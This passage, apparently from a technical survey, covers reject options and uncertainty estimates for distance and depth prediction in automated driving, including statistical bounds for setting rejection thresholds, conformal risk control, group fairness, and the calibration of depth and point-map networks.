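| Dataset | Prior-weighted metric | NLL | Area under the curve | AUROC (10% relative tolerance) |
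|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air quality | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Car fuel economy | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.08 | −0.42 |
| Energy efficiency | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.88 | −0.43 |
| Power plant | 0.33 | −0.27 | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Wine quality | 0.66 | −0.48 | −0.10 | 0.09 |

The test favored the new metric, because the researchers calculated the actual cost using prices drawn from the metric's own prior. They also moved the peak of the price distribution to 20%, 50% or 90% of the variance without changing the metric. It agreed slightly less well with the actual cost at 50% and 90%, but was still among the best measures.

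A case study on wind power is a harder test. The operator of a wind farm sells electricity a day ahead and may pay a penalty if the output differs from the bid, so not bidding can be better when the forecast is uncertain. Schneider and colleagues trained the ten models on data from June to November 2024 and calculated the profit each would have made in December. Their metric's median agreement with profit was 0.16, so it ranked about 26 of the 45 pairs of models correctly, compared with the 22 or 23 expected from guessing.

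Resampling the days of that one month gave a 5th to 95th percentile range of −0.16 to 0.38. Schneider and colleagues describe the agreement as the strongest and most stable of the measures they compared, but the range includes zero and overlaps with the ranges for all the other measures. Mean squared error, for example, had a median of 0.09 and a range of −0.47 to 0.64. Support for their metric therefore comes mainly from the mathematics and the controlled experiments.

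### A minimum report

Schneider and colleagues recommend keeping the usual measures and adding cost-based ones with their assumptions stated. For a system that must catch large errors, a useful report needs at least the following:

| Item | Reason |
|---|---|
| Average error with no rejection | AUSE and AUROC can improve when the model gets worse |
| Risk-acceptance curve, with values at the acceptance rates under consideration | An area includes rates that the system would never use |
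| The same curve for a simple score, such as predicted distance, on the same predictor | Beating random rejection is easy if errors grow with distance |
| AUROC, the share of failures missed at the chosen threshold, and the number of failures, for each tolerance | Scores with equal AUROCs can miss different numbers of failures, and a small number makes both figures imprecise |
| Predicted and observed error in bins, by score and by operating condition | Overestimates and underestimates can cancel in an overall average |
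| Total cost over a stated range of rejection prices | It allows a fair comparison between systems with different predictors |
| Confidence intervals from resampling whole recordings | Neighbouring frames often share the same error, so treating them as independent makes the intervals too narrow |

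## Setting the threshold and stating what it guarantees

A team usually sets the threshold to keep rejections within a fixed limit, cap the failure rate among accepted inputs, or reject a minimum share of all failures. Suppose a calibration set has 10,000 independent frames, of which 100 are failures. The table shows the results when the system accepts the frames with the lowest error scores.

| Acceptance rate | Accepted failures | Accepted failure rate | 95% upper bound on that rate | Share of failures rejected |
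|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 0.04% | 0.13% | 98% |
| 70% | 7 | 0.10% | 0.19% | 93% |
| 80% | 15 | 0.19% | 0.29% | 85% |
| 90% | 35 | 0.39% | 0.52% | 65% |
| 100% | 100 | 1.0% | 1.2% | 0% |

A user who can reject at most 10% of outputs would choose the 90% row, and the threshold is then a quantile of the scores, as in the plug-in procedure. If the failure rate among accepted outputs must stay below 0.2%, the user would choose the 70% row instead of the 80% row, where the observed rate is below 0.2% but its upper bound is not.

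For the third aim, the team ranks the failures by score. If the system rejects every frame that scores at least as high as the fifth-lowest failure, it has a 1 − 5/101, or 95%, probability of catching the next failure. This follows from the same ranking argument as in split conformal prediction. The system then accepts between 50% and 70% of frames.

That 95% is an average over possible calibration sets. To be 95% confident that the threshold will catch at least 95% of future failures, the team has to set it at the second-lowest failure score, which makes the system reject more than half of all frames. A team that sets the threshold at the lowest failure score needs 29 calibration failures to claim a 90% catch rate with 95% confidence, 59 to claim 95%, and 299 to claim 99%. If 1% of frames are failures, collecting 299 takes about 30,000 independent frames.

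### How many accepted cases a claim needs

The upper bounds in the table come from the binomial distribution. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, use the same bound to limit a classifier's error rate. For $k$ failures among $n$ accepted cases, the bound $b$ solves

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{n}{j} b^j (1-b)^{n-j} = \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the allowed chance of being wrong, here 5%. The bound is the failure rate at which seeing $k$ or fewer failures would be only 5% likely. With no failures, the equation reduces to $(1-b)^n = \delta$.

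| Failures among 3,000 accepted cases | Observed rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.16% |
| 2 | 0.07% | 0.21% |
| 5 | 0.17% | 0.35% |

Two failures therefore double the bound, and a team that sees two failures needs about 6,300 accepted cases to support a claim of 0.1%. Rejected cases don't count towards these numbers, so at a 70% acceptance rate, a team needs about 4,300 calibration cases to get 3,000 accepted ones.

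### Trying several thresholds

The bound holds for one threshold that the team chose without looking at the failures. Suppose a team tests 20 unrelated error scores, and each accepts a different set of 3,000 frames with a true failure rate of 0.1%. Each set has a 5% chance of containing no failures, but the chance that at least one of the 20 contains none is 64%. Thresholds on a single score accept overlapping sets, so the effect is smaller, but the team still tends to pick a threshold whose accepted frames happened to contain unusually few failures.

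The simplest correction divides $\delta$ by the number of thresholds. With five rows in the first table, each row needs a 99% bound instead of a 95% one. The bound at 70% acceptance rises from 0.19% to 0.23%, above the 0.2% limit, so the team must lower acceptance to 50%.

A less conservative method is to test the thresholds in a fixed order, from strict to loose, and stop at the first one that fails. In the table, 50% and 70% acceptance pass and 80% fails, so the team can use 70%. This method needs no correction, because it can approve a bad threshold only if it wrongly passes the first bad one, and the chance of that is at most 5%. The first threshold tested has to accept enough cases to pass. A team with plenty of data can also choose the threshold on one part of the calibration set and test it once on the rest.

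Geifman and El-Yaniv use a binary search, which tries about $\log_2 m$ thresholds for $m$ calibration examples, and they divide $\delta$ by that number. For 8,000 examples, this is 13 thresholds, and the division raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 0.10% to 0.19% when there are no failures among 3,000 accepted cases. But each threshold in the search depends on the result at the previous one, while their proof treats the thresholds as fixed. A strict correction would have to cover every threshold the search could have reached.

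They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, using a network with an error rate of about 6.5% when it rejected nothing. They asked for an error rate of at most 1% with 99.9% confidence and calibrated on about 5,000 images. The system accepted 79% of the test images and misclassified 0.92% of those.

In *Risk-Controlled Selective Prediction for Regression Deep Neural Network Models*, Jiang, Zhao and Wang (2020) brought this aim to regression. They look for the lowest rejection rate that keeps the regression risk below a bound. Rubi and Katz describe the paper's error score as a blended variance. If the team has set an error tolerance, each prediction either fails or doesn't, so the binomial bound applies unchanged. Squared error is harder to bound because a very rare but large error can dominate the average. If one frame in 3,000 is off by 100 m, it adds 3.3 m² to the mean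 squared error, yet a sample of 3,000 frames has a 37% chance of containing no such frame. Most guarantees for continuous losses therefore require a maximum loss, which the team can impose by capping the squared error.

### Consecutive video frames

At 20 frames a second, 3,000 frames cover two and a half minutes of driving. Suppose the recording shows 50 encounters with other vehicles, each 60 frames long, and the estimator either fails throughout an encounter or not at all. The recording then contains only 50 independent cases. If none of them is a failure, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below 5.8%.

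Real errors usually fall between this extreme and full independence. By a standard approximation, frames in groups of $m$ with a correlation of $\rho$ between their failures are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent cases. With $m = 60$ and $\rho = 0.3$, the 3,000 frames are worth about 160, and zero failures supports a rate below 1.9%. A team that has seen no failures cannot estimate $\rho$ from them. It could estimate the correlation at a tighter tolerance, where failures are more common, or simply count each encounter as one case. If several encounters share a cause, such as a dirty lens, the whole drive is the safer unit. The calibration and test sets should also come from different drives, since a random split of frames puts near-copies in both.

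### Limiting the average loss

Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced, extends conformal prediction from missed intervals to other bounded losses. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* shows how it applies to rejection. Let $L_i$ be the loss on calibration frame $i$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let $s_i$ be its error score. The system accepts a new frame with score $s$ if

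$$\frac{1 + \sum_{i:\, s_i \le s} L_i}{n + 1} \le \alpha.$$

The 1 in the numerator is the worst possible loss on the new frame. With 999 calibration frames, a limit $\alpha$ of 1% and a loss of 1 for each failure, the system accepts a frame if at most nine calibration failures have scores at or below its own.

This rule limits silent failures as a share of all frames, with rejected frames counted as non-failures. If the system accepts half of its frames, a 1% limit allows up to 2% of the accepted predictions to be failures. This limit is the right one for capping total harm, such as the number of silent failures per year. A user who has to rely on each accepted prediction needs a limit on the failure rate among accepted predictions.

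The rule's guarantee also holds only on average over calibration sets. In the example with 999 frames, the true rate of silent failures averages 1%, but one calibration set in 20 gives a threshold with a rate above about 1.6%. The system then keeps that threshold until someone recalibrates it. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) contrasts such guarantees in expectation with those of the Learn-then-Test framework, which hold with high probability for the particular calibration set. The terminology varies, and *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) uses the name "conformal risk control" for a procedure built on the binomial bound.

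To limit the average loss per accepted case, *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* gives each new input a number $E \ge 0$, calculated from the calibration data so that the average of $E$ times the unknown loss is at most 1. A high $E$ is therefore evidence of a low loss. For a batch of $m$ inputs, the system accepts the largest number $r$ for which at least $r$ inputs have

$$E \ge \frac{m}{\alpha r}.$$

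For example, in a batch of 100 with a 5% limit, the method can accept 40 inputs if at least 40 have an $E$ of 50 or more. The expected average loss among the accepted inputs is then at most 5%, counting the loss as zero when a batch has no acceptances.

This suits a hospital that reviews 50 predictions each morning, but it is less useful for a car that has to decide on each frame as it arrives. In a batch of one, the average over accepted inputs is either the loss on that input or zero, so the guarantee reduces to the limit on total loss.

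### Intervals on accepted inputs

The interval coverage of conformal prediction intervals can also fall once the system rejects inputs. Suppose 90% intervals miss the true distance on 100 of 1,000 frames, and 75 of those misses are among the 500 frames with the narrowest intervals. If the system rejects the other 500 frames, the remaining intervals contain the true distance only 85% of the time, although the original guarantee still holds over all 1,000 frames. Interval coverage on accepted inputs can instead rise if the score leads the system to reject mainly inputs whose intervals miss.

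If the rejection rule is fixed in advance, calibrating only on accepted frames solves the problem. In the earlier example with nine calibration frames, a width limit of 4 m leaves five of them. The correction for 80% intervals is the fifth smallest distance outside the bounds, which is now 0.5 m instead of 1.0 m.

A guarantee is harder to establish if the rejection threshold comes from the same calibration data. The calibration frames helped determine the threshold but the new frame did not, so the accepted calibration frames are no longer exchangeable with it. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Xu, Guo and Wei, 2025) offers two solutions. The first includes the new input's score when calculating the rejection threshold, which treats all inputs alike and restores exchangeability. It then calibrates the prediction set on the accepted examples, but has to repeat the calculation for every new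 input.

The second solution calculates both thresholds once and adds safety margins. Let $\hat q$ be the observed acceptance rate, $\hat N$ the total loss on accepted examples divided by the number of all examples, and $K$ the number of threshold pairs that the team considers. The procedure requires

$$\hat N + \sqrt{\frac{\log(4K/\delta)}{2n}} \;\le\; \alpha\left(\hat q - \sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\delta)}{2n}}\right).$$

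These margins are too wide for rare failures. With a 1% limit, 70% acceptance and 100 pairs, the team needs about 93,000 calibration examples even if it observes no loss. For yes-or-no failures, the binomial bound corrected for 100 thresholds needs only about 760 accepted cases.

Xu and colleagues tested both versions on classifying photographs and grading eye disease, and left regression to future work. In every test, the risk on accepted images stayed within the limit. But the experiments do not seem to match the proof of the second version. With a 10% limit, 70% acceptance and the 10,000 calibration images they describe, the rule above would keep the accepted risk below about 8%, even with a single pair of thresholds. They report about 9.6%, which suggests that they used a smaller margin.

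*A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Yu and Liu, 2026) reduces the margin by using the observed variance of the loss, which is small when failures are rare. In the paper's analysis, the margin grows with the square root of one over the minimum acceptance rate, which is a factor of 3.2 at 10% acceptance, compared with 10 for the standard method. The procedure also gives lower bounds on the acceptance rate and on the system's net benefit (the value of its answers minus the penalty for rejections), and it indicates when no threshold on the list meets the limits.

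On COCO, a collection of everyday images, it could certify acceptance rates 22 percentage points higher than the standard method could. On ADE20K, another image collection, the simpler bound did better. These results come from classification and segmentation tasks, so a team working on distance estimates should compare the bounds on its own data.

### When rejection makes a group worse

The average failure rate over accepted inputs can hide a much higher rate in one group, and rejection can increase a group's error while the overall error falls. *Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria* demonstrates this with two inputs, $X_1$ and $X_2$, spread evenly between 0 and 1. The target is their sum plus noise. For the majority, 90% of the data, the noise has variance $0.1X_1 + 0.15X_2$. For the minority, the variance is $0.1X_1 + 0.15(1 - X_2)$, so a high $X_2$ means more noise for the majority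 but less for the minority.

The model's inputs do not include the group, so its best variance estimate is an average weighted towards the majority, $0.1X_1 + 0.12X_2 + 0.015$. It therefore accepts inputs with a low $X_2$, which are the noisiest in the minority. The table shows the mean squared errors these formulas give when the system rejects half of its inputs.

| Group | No rejection | Score uses $X_1$ and $X_2$ | Score uses $X_1$ only |
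|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0.125 | 0.082 | 0.100 |
| Minority | 0.125 | 0.140 | 0.100 |
| Overall | 0.125 | 0.088 | 0.100 |

Ranking by both inputs lowers the overall error by 30% but raises the minority group's error by 12%. Leaving $X_2$ out of the score lowers the error for both groups, though the overall error is higher than when ranking by both inputs.

The researchers found the same pattern in data on the annual medical expenses of 662 women and 338 men. As the system rejected more predictions, the error fell for women and rose for men. To fix this, they train the network to use features chosen so that, for any given feature values, the target has the same mean and variance in every group. They prove that each group's error then falls as the system rejects more predictions. The system needs group labels only during training.

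On the medical data, this reduced the area under the men's risk-acceptance curve from 0.044 to 0.017 and the women's from 0.034 to 0.021. The test set had only about 200 people, roughly 68 of them men, and results varied widely between runs. On data about crime in US communities, the minority's area fell from 0.035 to 0.030, while the overall area rose from 0.0075 to 0.0079.

For a distance estimator, the groups might be night driving, rain or motorcycles. The most direct safeguard is to calculate the upper bound separately for each group. Claiming a failure rate of at most 0.1% at night then requires 3,000 independent accepted nighttime cases with no failures.

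### Changed conditions

All these guarantees assume that new inputs are exchangeable with the calibration data. A change in the mix of conditions alone breaks this assumption. Suppose the system rejects 10% of daytime frames and 40% of night frames, and the failure rates among accepted frames are 0.5% by day and 5% at night. If 10% of the calibration frames are from night, the system rejects 13% of them overall, and the failure rate among those it accepts is 0.8%. In winter, when half the frames are from night, it rejects 25% and the failure rate among accepted frames rises to 2.3%, although neither the model nor the threshold has changed.

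Here the rejection rate nearly doubles, so the operator can see that something has changed, but other changes may not affect it. If the camera mount slips and the camera tilts down, a method that assumes a flat road can greatly overestimate distances. Unless the error score depends on the camera's pitch, the rejection rate may stay at 13% while many accepted predictions become dangerous. Operators should therefore monitor the rejection rate and keep collecting true distances for a sample of accepted frames.

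When only the mix of inputs changes, the team can reweight the calibration data. In the winter example, each night frame would count five times and each daytime frame 0.56 times. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* extends its guarantees to this case. But the team has to know the new mix, and the estimate is imprecise when it depends on a few heavily weighted night frames. Reweighting does not help with the tilted camera, which changes the errors on frames that would otherwise look familiar. Yu and Liu do not claim that their certificate holds when conditions change.

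### A detectability rating

The car industry commonly uses failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to list the ways a system can fail. Engineers rate each failure by how severe it is, how often it occurs and how likely the system or its developers are to detect it. The handbook of the American and German industry associations, AIAG and VDA, has one scale for detection by tests during development and another for monitoring while the vehicle is in use, which is the scale that applies to a reject option.

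The relevant figure for this rating is the share of failures that the system rejects. The accepted failure rate also depends on how often failures occur, which has its own rating in FMEA. If a model fails on 20 of 10,000 frames and the system never rejects anything, the accepted failure rate is 0.2% even though the system detects none of the failures.

Suppose a test set has 20,000 independent frames and the system rejects 10% of them. The table shows the results for two tolerances, with the same model, scores and threshold.

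| Tolerance | Failures | Rejected failures | Share rejected (95% confidence interval) | Accepted failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 400 | 300 | 75% (70–79%) | 0.56% |
| 6.7 m | 100 | 97 | 97% (91–99%) | 0.02% |

ISO 26262 rates diagnostic coverage of hardware faults as low from 60%, medium from 90% and high from 99%. If a team applied the same boundaries to its reject option, changing the tolerance from 3 m to 6.7 m would raise the rating from low to medium. The team therefore has to derive the tolerance from the hazard, as in the braking calculation, before it sees these results.

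The rating should use the lower end of the confidence interval for the share of failures that the system rejects. If the test set had only 20 failures and the system rejected 19, the share would be 95%, but the interval would run from 75% to almost 100%, which would support only a low rating. The share should be reported with the overall rejection rate, because a system that rejects half of its inputs at random also rejects about half of its failures.

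Rejecting a failure helps only if the fallback works in time. If the system rejects 97% of failures but the radar that takes over is unavailable in 10% of those cases, only 87% of failures end safely, and the rating drops back to low.

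## Depth and distance estimates from images

The program in the earlier examples measured one vehicle and calculated one distance. A depth network estimates a distance for every pixel, which is about 466,000 estimates for a KITTI frame of about 1,242 × 375 pixels. A braking function needs only a few distances, so its designers have to decide how to combine the pixel estimates and whether to reject single pixels, whole vehicles or whole frames.

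Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image*, distinguish metric depth, which is in metres, from relative depth, which leaves the overall scale unknown. Braking requires metric depth. For $n$ pixels with true depths $y_i$ and estimates $\hat y_i$, the usual error measures are the absolute relative error and the RMSE,

$$\text{AbsRel} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{|y_i - \hat y_i|}{y_i}, \qquad \text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (y_i - \hat y_i)^2},$$

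and the share of pixels, written $\delta_1$, for which

$$\max\left(\frac{\hat y_i}{y_i}, \frac{y_i}{\hat y_i}\right) < 1.25.$$

Suppose a network estimates 6 m for a pixel at 5 m and 72 m for a pixel at 60 m. Both estimates have a relative error of 20% and pass the ratio test. The RMSE is 8.5 m, and almost all of it comes from the distant pixel.

The ratio test accepts large errors at long range. At 40 m, any estimate between 32 and 50 m passes. In the braking example, the largest tolerable overestimate was only 6.7 m, and the ratio test accepts larger overestimates at every distance beyond about 27 m.

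All three measures also average over pixels. A car 30 m away might cover 60 × 50 pixels, or 0.6% of a KITTI frame. If the network's depth estimates are badly wrong for the car and right everywhere else, $\delta_1$ is still 99.4%.

### Where the true depth is missing or wrong

KITTI's true depths come from a lidar, a laser scanner that measures only about 5% of the pixels in each image, according to Liu and colleagues. The car in the example would have roughly 150 measured pixels if the laser points were evenly spread. Lidar is also noisier for distant and moving objects. Indoor depth cameras often leave gaps or false values on windows and mirrors. These surfaces are hard for a depth network too, so a test can leave out the pixels where the network is worst. Synthetic images have exact depths everywhere but are less realistic.

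Object edges cause a different problem. Suppose a car is 10 m away and the wall behind it is 50 m away. If an edge pixel seems equally likely to belong to either, the best estimate under squared error is 30 m, where there is no object. The reference distance can also be wrong at edges. If the lidar and camera are misaligned by one pixel, an edge pixel of the car can get the wall's distance, and a correct estimate is then counted as a 40 m error.

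### Five scores for one depth network

In *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models*, Landgraf, Qin and Ulrich (2025) compared five error scores on Depth Anything V2, a general-purpose depth network. They fine-tuned it to output depth in metres on four datasets: indoor rooms (NYUv2), city streets (Cityscapes), household objects (HOPE) and aerial photographs (UseGeo). Two of the scores come from a second output added to the network, either a variance trained with the Gaussian likelihood or a learned confidence. The other three use the variance between several depth estimates, which come from mirrored copies of the image, ten output heads on a shared network, or dropout.

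They counted a pixel as inaccurate if it failed the ratio test, and flagged the half of each image's pixels with the highest scores. The table gives the share of inaccurate pixels that each method flagged with the largest version of the network. Flagging at random would catch about 50% of them.

| Method | NYUv2 | Cityscapes | HOPE | UseGeo | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian likelihood | 91% | 62% | 61% | 29% | 57 ms |
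| Dropout | 80% | 58% | 58% | 67% | 570 ms |
| Ten output heads | 73% | 57% | 57% | 58% | 132 ms |
| Mirrored copies | 60% | 43% | 58% | 60% | 173 ms |
| Learned confidence | 27% | 49% | 43% | 48% | 57 ms |

Landgraf and colleagues favour the Gaussian likelihood, which was best on three datasets and took no longer than the network without a score. On Cityscapes it raised accuracy ($\delta_1$) from 56% to 63% with the largest network but lowered it from 70% to 67% with the smallest. They attribute the poor result on UseGeo to the large distances in aerial images, which inflate the loss, and they did not adjust the training settings to compensate.

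The percentages probably overstate the differences. They appear to be averages over images, so an image with ten inaccurate pixels counts as much as one with 100,000. Other figures in the paper allow a rough correction. On NYUv2 with the Gaussian likelihood, 95.9% of all pixels and 98.0% of those in the unflagged half were accurate. The unflagged half therefore contained about a quarter of the inaccurate pixels, which means the score flagged about 76% of them rather than 91%. The same calculation for UseGeo gives about 42% to 53% for the five methods, which is close to chance.

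The Cityscapes figures are harder to explain. With the Gaussian likelihood, 63% of all pixels were accurate, but only 58% of the unflagged ones were. This should not happen if the score flags inaccurate pixels more often than chance. The figures for HOPE have the same inconsistency. One possible cause is that the uncertainty measures treated pixels without a true depth, such as sky, as inaccurate, so a score could do well by flagging them.

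The median cut flags half the pixels in every image, however accurate the predictions are, so it cannot be used to reject a whole frame. The comparison also does not test whether a score finds the worst 1% of pixels.

### Depth networks trained without true depths

Because true depths are expensive to measure, many depth networks learn from pairs of images instead. The network estimates the depth in one image, a program uses that depth to reconstruct the image from a second view, and training reduces the difference between the reconstruction and the original. *On the uncertainty of self-supervised monocular depth estimation* (Poggi, Aleotti and colleagues, 2020) was the first broad comparison of error scores for such networks.

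A variance head is harder to train here because there are no depth residuals. It can learn to predict the mismatch between the images, but the mismatch doesn't reliably indicate the depth error. On a blank wall, for example, almost any depth gives a good match. If the two views come from one moving camera, the network must also estimate the camera's motion, and an error in either estimate could cause a poor match.

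Poggi and colleagues' solution, self-teaching, uses the Laplace loss to train a second network to reproduce the first network's depths. The second network then learns from depth residuals, and its score no longer mixes in the camera's motion. However, these residuals are differences from the first network's output. If the first network always places motorcycles too far away, the second can copy the mistake and give it a low variance. *MonoProb* (2023) later reformulated the training so that the uncertainty reflects the expected depth error.

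### Scoring a finished network with gradients

Hornauer, El-Ghoussani and Belagiannis (2025), in *Revisiting Gradient-based Uncertainty for Monocular Depth Estimation*, score a finished depth network without any further training. Their standard version has four steps:

1. Run the network on the image and on its mirror image, and flip the second depth map back.
2. Square the difference between the two depths at each pixel.
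3. Calculate the gradient of this difference with respect to the features in one of the network's later layers. Keep the largest value at each position, and enlarge the result to the size of the image.
4. Rescale the values so that they run from 0 to 1.

They report AUSE and AURG. AURG divided by the sum of the two is the share of the oracle's gain that a score achieves. The table shows this share for networks trained on KITTI with video from one camera and for networks trained on NYU with true depths. A negative share means that the score does worse than random rejection.

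| Score | KITTI, RMSE | KITTI, AbsRel | NYU, RMSE | NYU, AbsRel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 84% | 50% | 32% | 29% |
| Difference from mirror image | 13% | 21% | 26% | 20% |
| Dropout in the finished network | 75% | 47% | 42% | 0% |
| Separately trained error network | −10% | −17% | 46% | 21% |
| Likelihood, trained with the depth | 26% | 34% | 57% | 34% |

The gradient method was clearly best on KITTI, where the networks were trained without true depths. Self-teaching achieved 39% of the oracle's gain in RMSE there. On NYU, where true depths were available, the trained likelihood did better than the gradient method on both measures. With the smaller KITTI network, the gradient method took 19 ms per image, compared with 6 ms for a trained likelihood and 53 ms for dropout.

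The 84% may partly reflect distance, because distant pixels dominate the RMSE and Hornauer and colleagues did not include predicted depth as one of the scores they compared. The improvement in relative error, which depends less on distance, was much smaller.

The method also compares pixels only within a single image. Because of the fourth step, the worst pixel gets a score of 1 whether its error is 1 m or 30 m. A developer who wants to reject frames would have to keep the unscaled gradients and test them. Even those would not reveal an error that is the same in both views, because the difference between the two estimates is zero if, for example, the network overestimates every distance by 20% in both the image and its mirror image.

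### Confidence in point-map models

DUSt3R, a network that reconstructs a scene from two images, outputs a point map, which gives a 3D position for each pixel. VGGT does this for any number of images and also estimates where the cameras were. Both output a confidence $C$ for each pixel. According to *D²USt3R* (2025), DUSt3R's confidence was meant to keep faulty reference points from affecting training, but other programs now use such confidences to filter and weight the results.

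Deng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Calibration Audit of Confidence in Feed-Forward 3D Reconstruction Models*, work out what this confidence means. For a pixel with error $e$, the loss is

$$L = Ce - \alpha \log C,$$

where $\alpha$ is a constant. The first term makes high confidence costly when the error is large, and the second rewards high confidence. Setting the derivative $e - \alpha/C$ to zero gives $C = \alpha/e$. The network gives many similar pixels the same confidence, so the best value is $\alpha$ divided by their mean error. With $\alpha = 0.2$, a mean error of 0.05 gives a confidence of 4 and a mean error of 0.1 gives a confidence of 2.

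Substituting $b = \alpha/C$ turns the loss into

$$L = \alpha\left(\frac{e}{b} + \log b\right) - \alpha\log\alpha,$$

which is the Laplace loss multiplied by $\alpha$, plus a constant. The confidence is therefore a Laplace scale in other symbols.

Two other papers dispute this reading. Hillemann, Langendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quality of VGGT*, call the loss a heuristic not derived from a likelihood, and *Trust It or Not* (2026) says the confidence is not a probabilistic uncertainty. The algebra is exact when $e$ is the error in a single number such as depth. For a 3D position, a proper likelihood of this form would need $3\log b$ instead of $\log b$. VGGT's loss also adds the error in the slope between neighbouring pixels, so its confidence reflects a mixture of two errors.

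The confidence can only express errors up to a limit. The network calculates it as $C = 1 + e^x$, so it is always above 1, and the implied error $\alpha/C$ is always below $\alpha$. Training first divides all positions by their mean distance from the origin. If that distance is 20 m and $\alpha$ is 0.2, the implied error stays below 4 m, even for a pixel that is likely to be off by 15 m.

### How well the confidences rank errors

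Deng and colleagues tested seven models on 13 datasets. Within an image, the median rank correlation between implied and actual error was 0.43. That is a good result, since Pernot found that even correct uncertainties typically reach only about 0.5. VGGT had the lowest correlation, at 0.21. In half of the tests, however, the correlation was negative on more than 8% of images.

The implied error sizes were much less reliable. Actual errors were typically 2.4 times as large, and the gap was widest where the models were most confident. The cause resembles the problem with variance heads. A new confidence output that Deng and colleagues trained for DUSt3R was calibrated on the training frames but overconfident on others.

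Their correction replaces the implied error $b$ with $kb^p$, where $k$ and $p$ are constants fitted to labelled scenes. The typical discrepancy fell to a factor of 1.11 on other scenes from the same dataset, and was 1.35 when the constants came from other datasets. But even with constants from the same dataset, 90% intervals contained between 85% and 95% of the true positions in only about a third of scenes. A fixed confidence threshold therefore accepts much larger errors in some scenes than in others.

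Hillemann and colleagues examined VGGT on 15 scenes from DTU, a set of objects scanned in a laboratory. They treated points more than 1 mm from the reference as inaccurate and flagged the less confident half of all points. The flagged half contained 61% of the inaccurate points from the point maps and 54% of those calculated from depth maps, hardly better than the 50% expected by chance. Errors were larger at the edges of objects. VGGT had very low confidence in the windows of a model house, although its errors there were only slightly above average. The researchers suspect that it had learned to assign low confidence to glass, although these windows had none.

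### From many pixels to one distance

To get one distance for a car, a program can average the depths of the pixels that another network has labelled as the car. If the car is at 20 m and 15% of those pixels actually show a wall at 60 m, the average is 26 m, but the median is still 20 m. Leaving out pixels near the outline also helps by removing most of the blurred edge.

Working out the error of the pooled distance is harder. Suppose a car covers 1,000 pixels and each depth has a variance of 4 m², a standard deviation of 2 m. If the errors were independent, the variance of their average would be 4/1,000 = 0.004 m², a standard deviation of 6 cm. But neighbouring pixels share most of their causes of error, such as a wrong guess about the car's size. The earlier correction for consecutive video frames applies here too. If every pair of errors has a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the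 average is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right).$$

| Correlation between pixel errors | Standard deviation of the average |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 m |
| 0.01 | 0.21 m |
| 0.1 | 0.64 m |
| 0.5 | 1.41 m |
| 1 | 2.00 m |

With a correlation of 0.5, the true standard deviation is 22 times the value calculated by assuming independence. For a tolerance of 3 m and Gaussian errors, the probability of a failure is about 3%, whereas assuming independence, it would be practically zero. Even a correlation of 0.01 more than triples the standard deviation, and adding pixels barely reduces it.

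If the correlation is unknown, the average of the pixels' standard deviations, here 2 m, is a safe upper limit, provided those standard deviations are correct. A better approach is to treat each vehicle as one example. The team calculates the pooled distance for vehicles with a known true distance, then trains an error predictor on the residuals. Its inputs could include the average pixel score, the number of pixels, the spread of their depths and the pooled distance. The residuals already include the shared errors, so the team doesn't have to estimate a correlation.

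### When the whole image has the wrong scale

Some errors affect every pixel. Suppose a network was trained on images from a camera with a focal length of 1,250 pixels and now runs on images from one with 1,000. Every vehicle looks smaller than it would at the same distance in the training images, so the network may overestimate all distances by 25% and place a car at 50 m when it is at 40 m. Liu and colleagues describe newer networks that take the camera's properties as an input or convert each image to match a standard camera, which should reduce this error if the stated properties are correct.

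A point-map model's confidence may not reflect errors in overall scale. Five of the seven models that Deng and colleagues tested always divide the predicted positions by their own mean distance before computing the training error. A prediction that is 25% too large everywhere then has no training error, so the model cannot learn to lower its confidence in such predictions. The other two, MASt3R and CUT3R, learn from scale errors only on datasets with distances in metres.

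The estimated camera position is another shared source of error, and *Does VGGT Know What It Does Not Know?* (2026) points out that VGGT and similar models give no uncertainty for it. Hillemann and colleagues suspect that this is the main reason for the overconfidence in their depth-map results, because converting those depths to 3D points requires the camera position.

Tests can also hide scale errors. Hillemann and colleagues aligned and scaled each reconstruction to match the reference before measuring distances between the two. This is reasonable for judging shape, but a braking function has no reference for correcting the scale of its estimates.

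A car's software can check the scale of the depth estimates against a known length, such as the camera's height above the road. If the camera is 1.5 m above the road and the predicted 3D points put the road 1.875 m below it, the scale is probably 25% too large. The software could divide all distances by 1.25 or reject the frame. The check needs a visible stretch of flat road and assumes that the scale error is the same across the image. A radar measurement of the distance to one vehicle could also serve as the known length.

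### Rejecting a pixel, an object or a frame

The choice depends on which errors the pixels share and on what uses the estimate.

| What the system rejects | Suitable for | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel | Maps and 3D models, where other images can fill the gap | A missing obstacle looks like free space |
| Object | Braking and distance keeping | The object detector may miss the object entirely |
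| Frame | Wrong scale, wrong camera position, dirty lens | Good estimates are lost along with bad ones |

A program that rejects pixels should mark them as unknown. Otherwise, rejecting the uncertain pixels on a distant pedestrian could remove the pedestrian from the map, which is worse than keeping a poor distance estimate.

For braking, it is usually best to reject distance estimates for individual vehicles, because the controller acts on the distance to one vehicle. If each frame contained ten vehicles and the system rejected each estimate independently with a probability of 5%, rejecting the whole frame whenever one estimate was uncertain would discard about 40% of frames. Frame-level rejection should depend on a separate check for errors that affect the whole image, such as a check of the camera's height above the predicted road.

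## Forecast trajectories of vehicles and pedestrians

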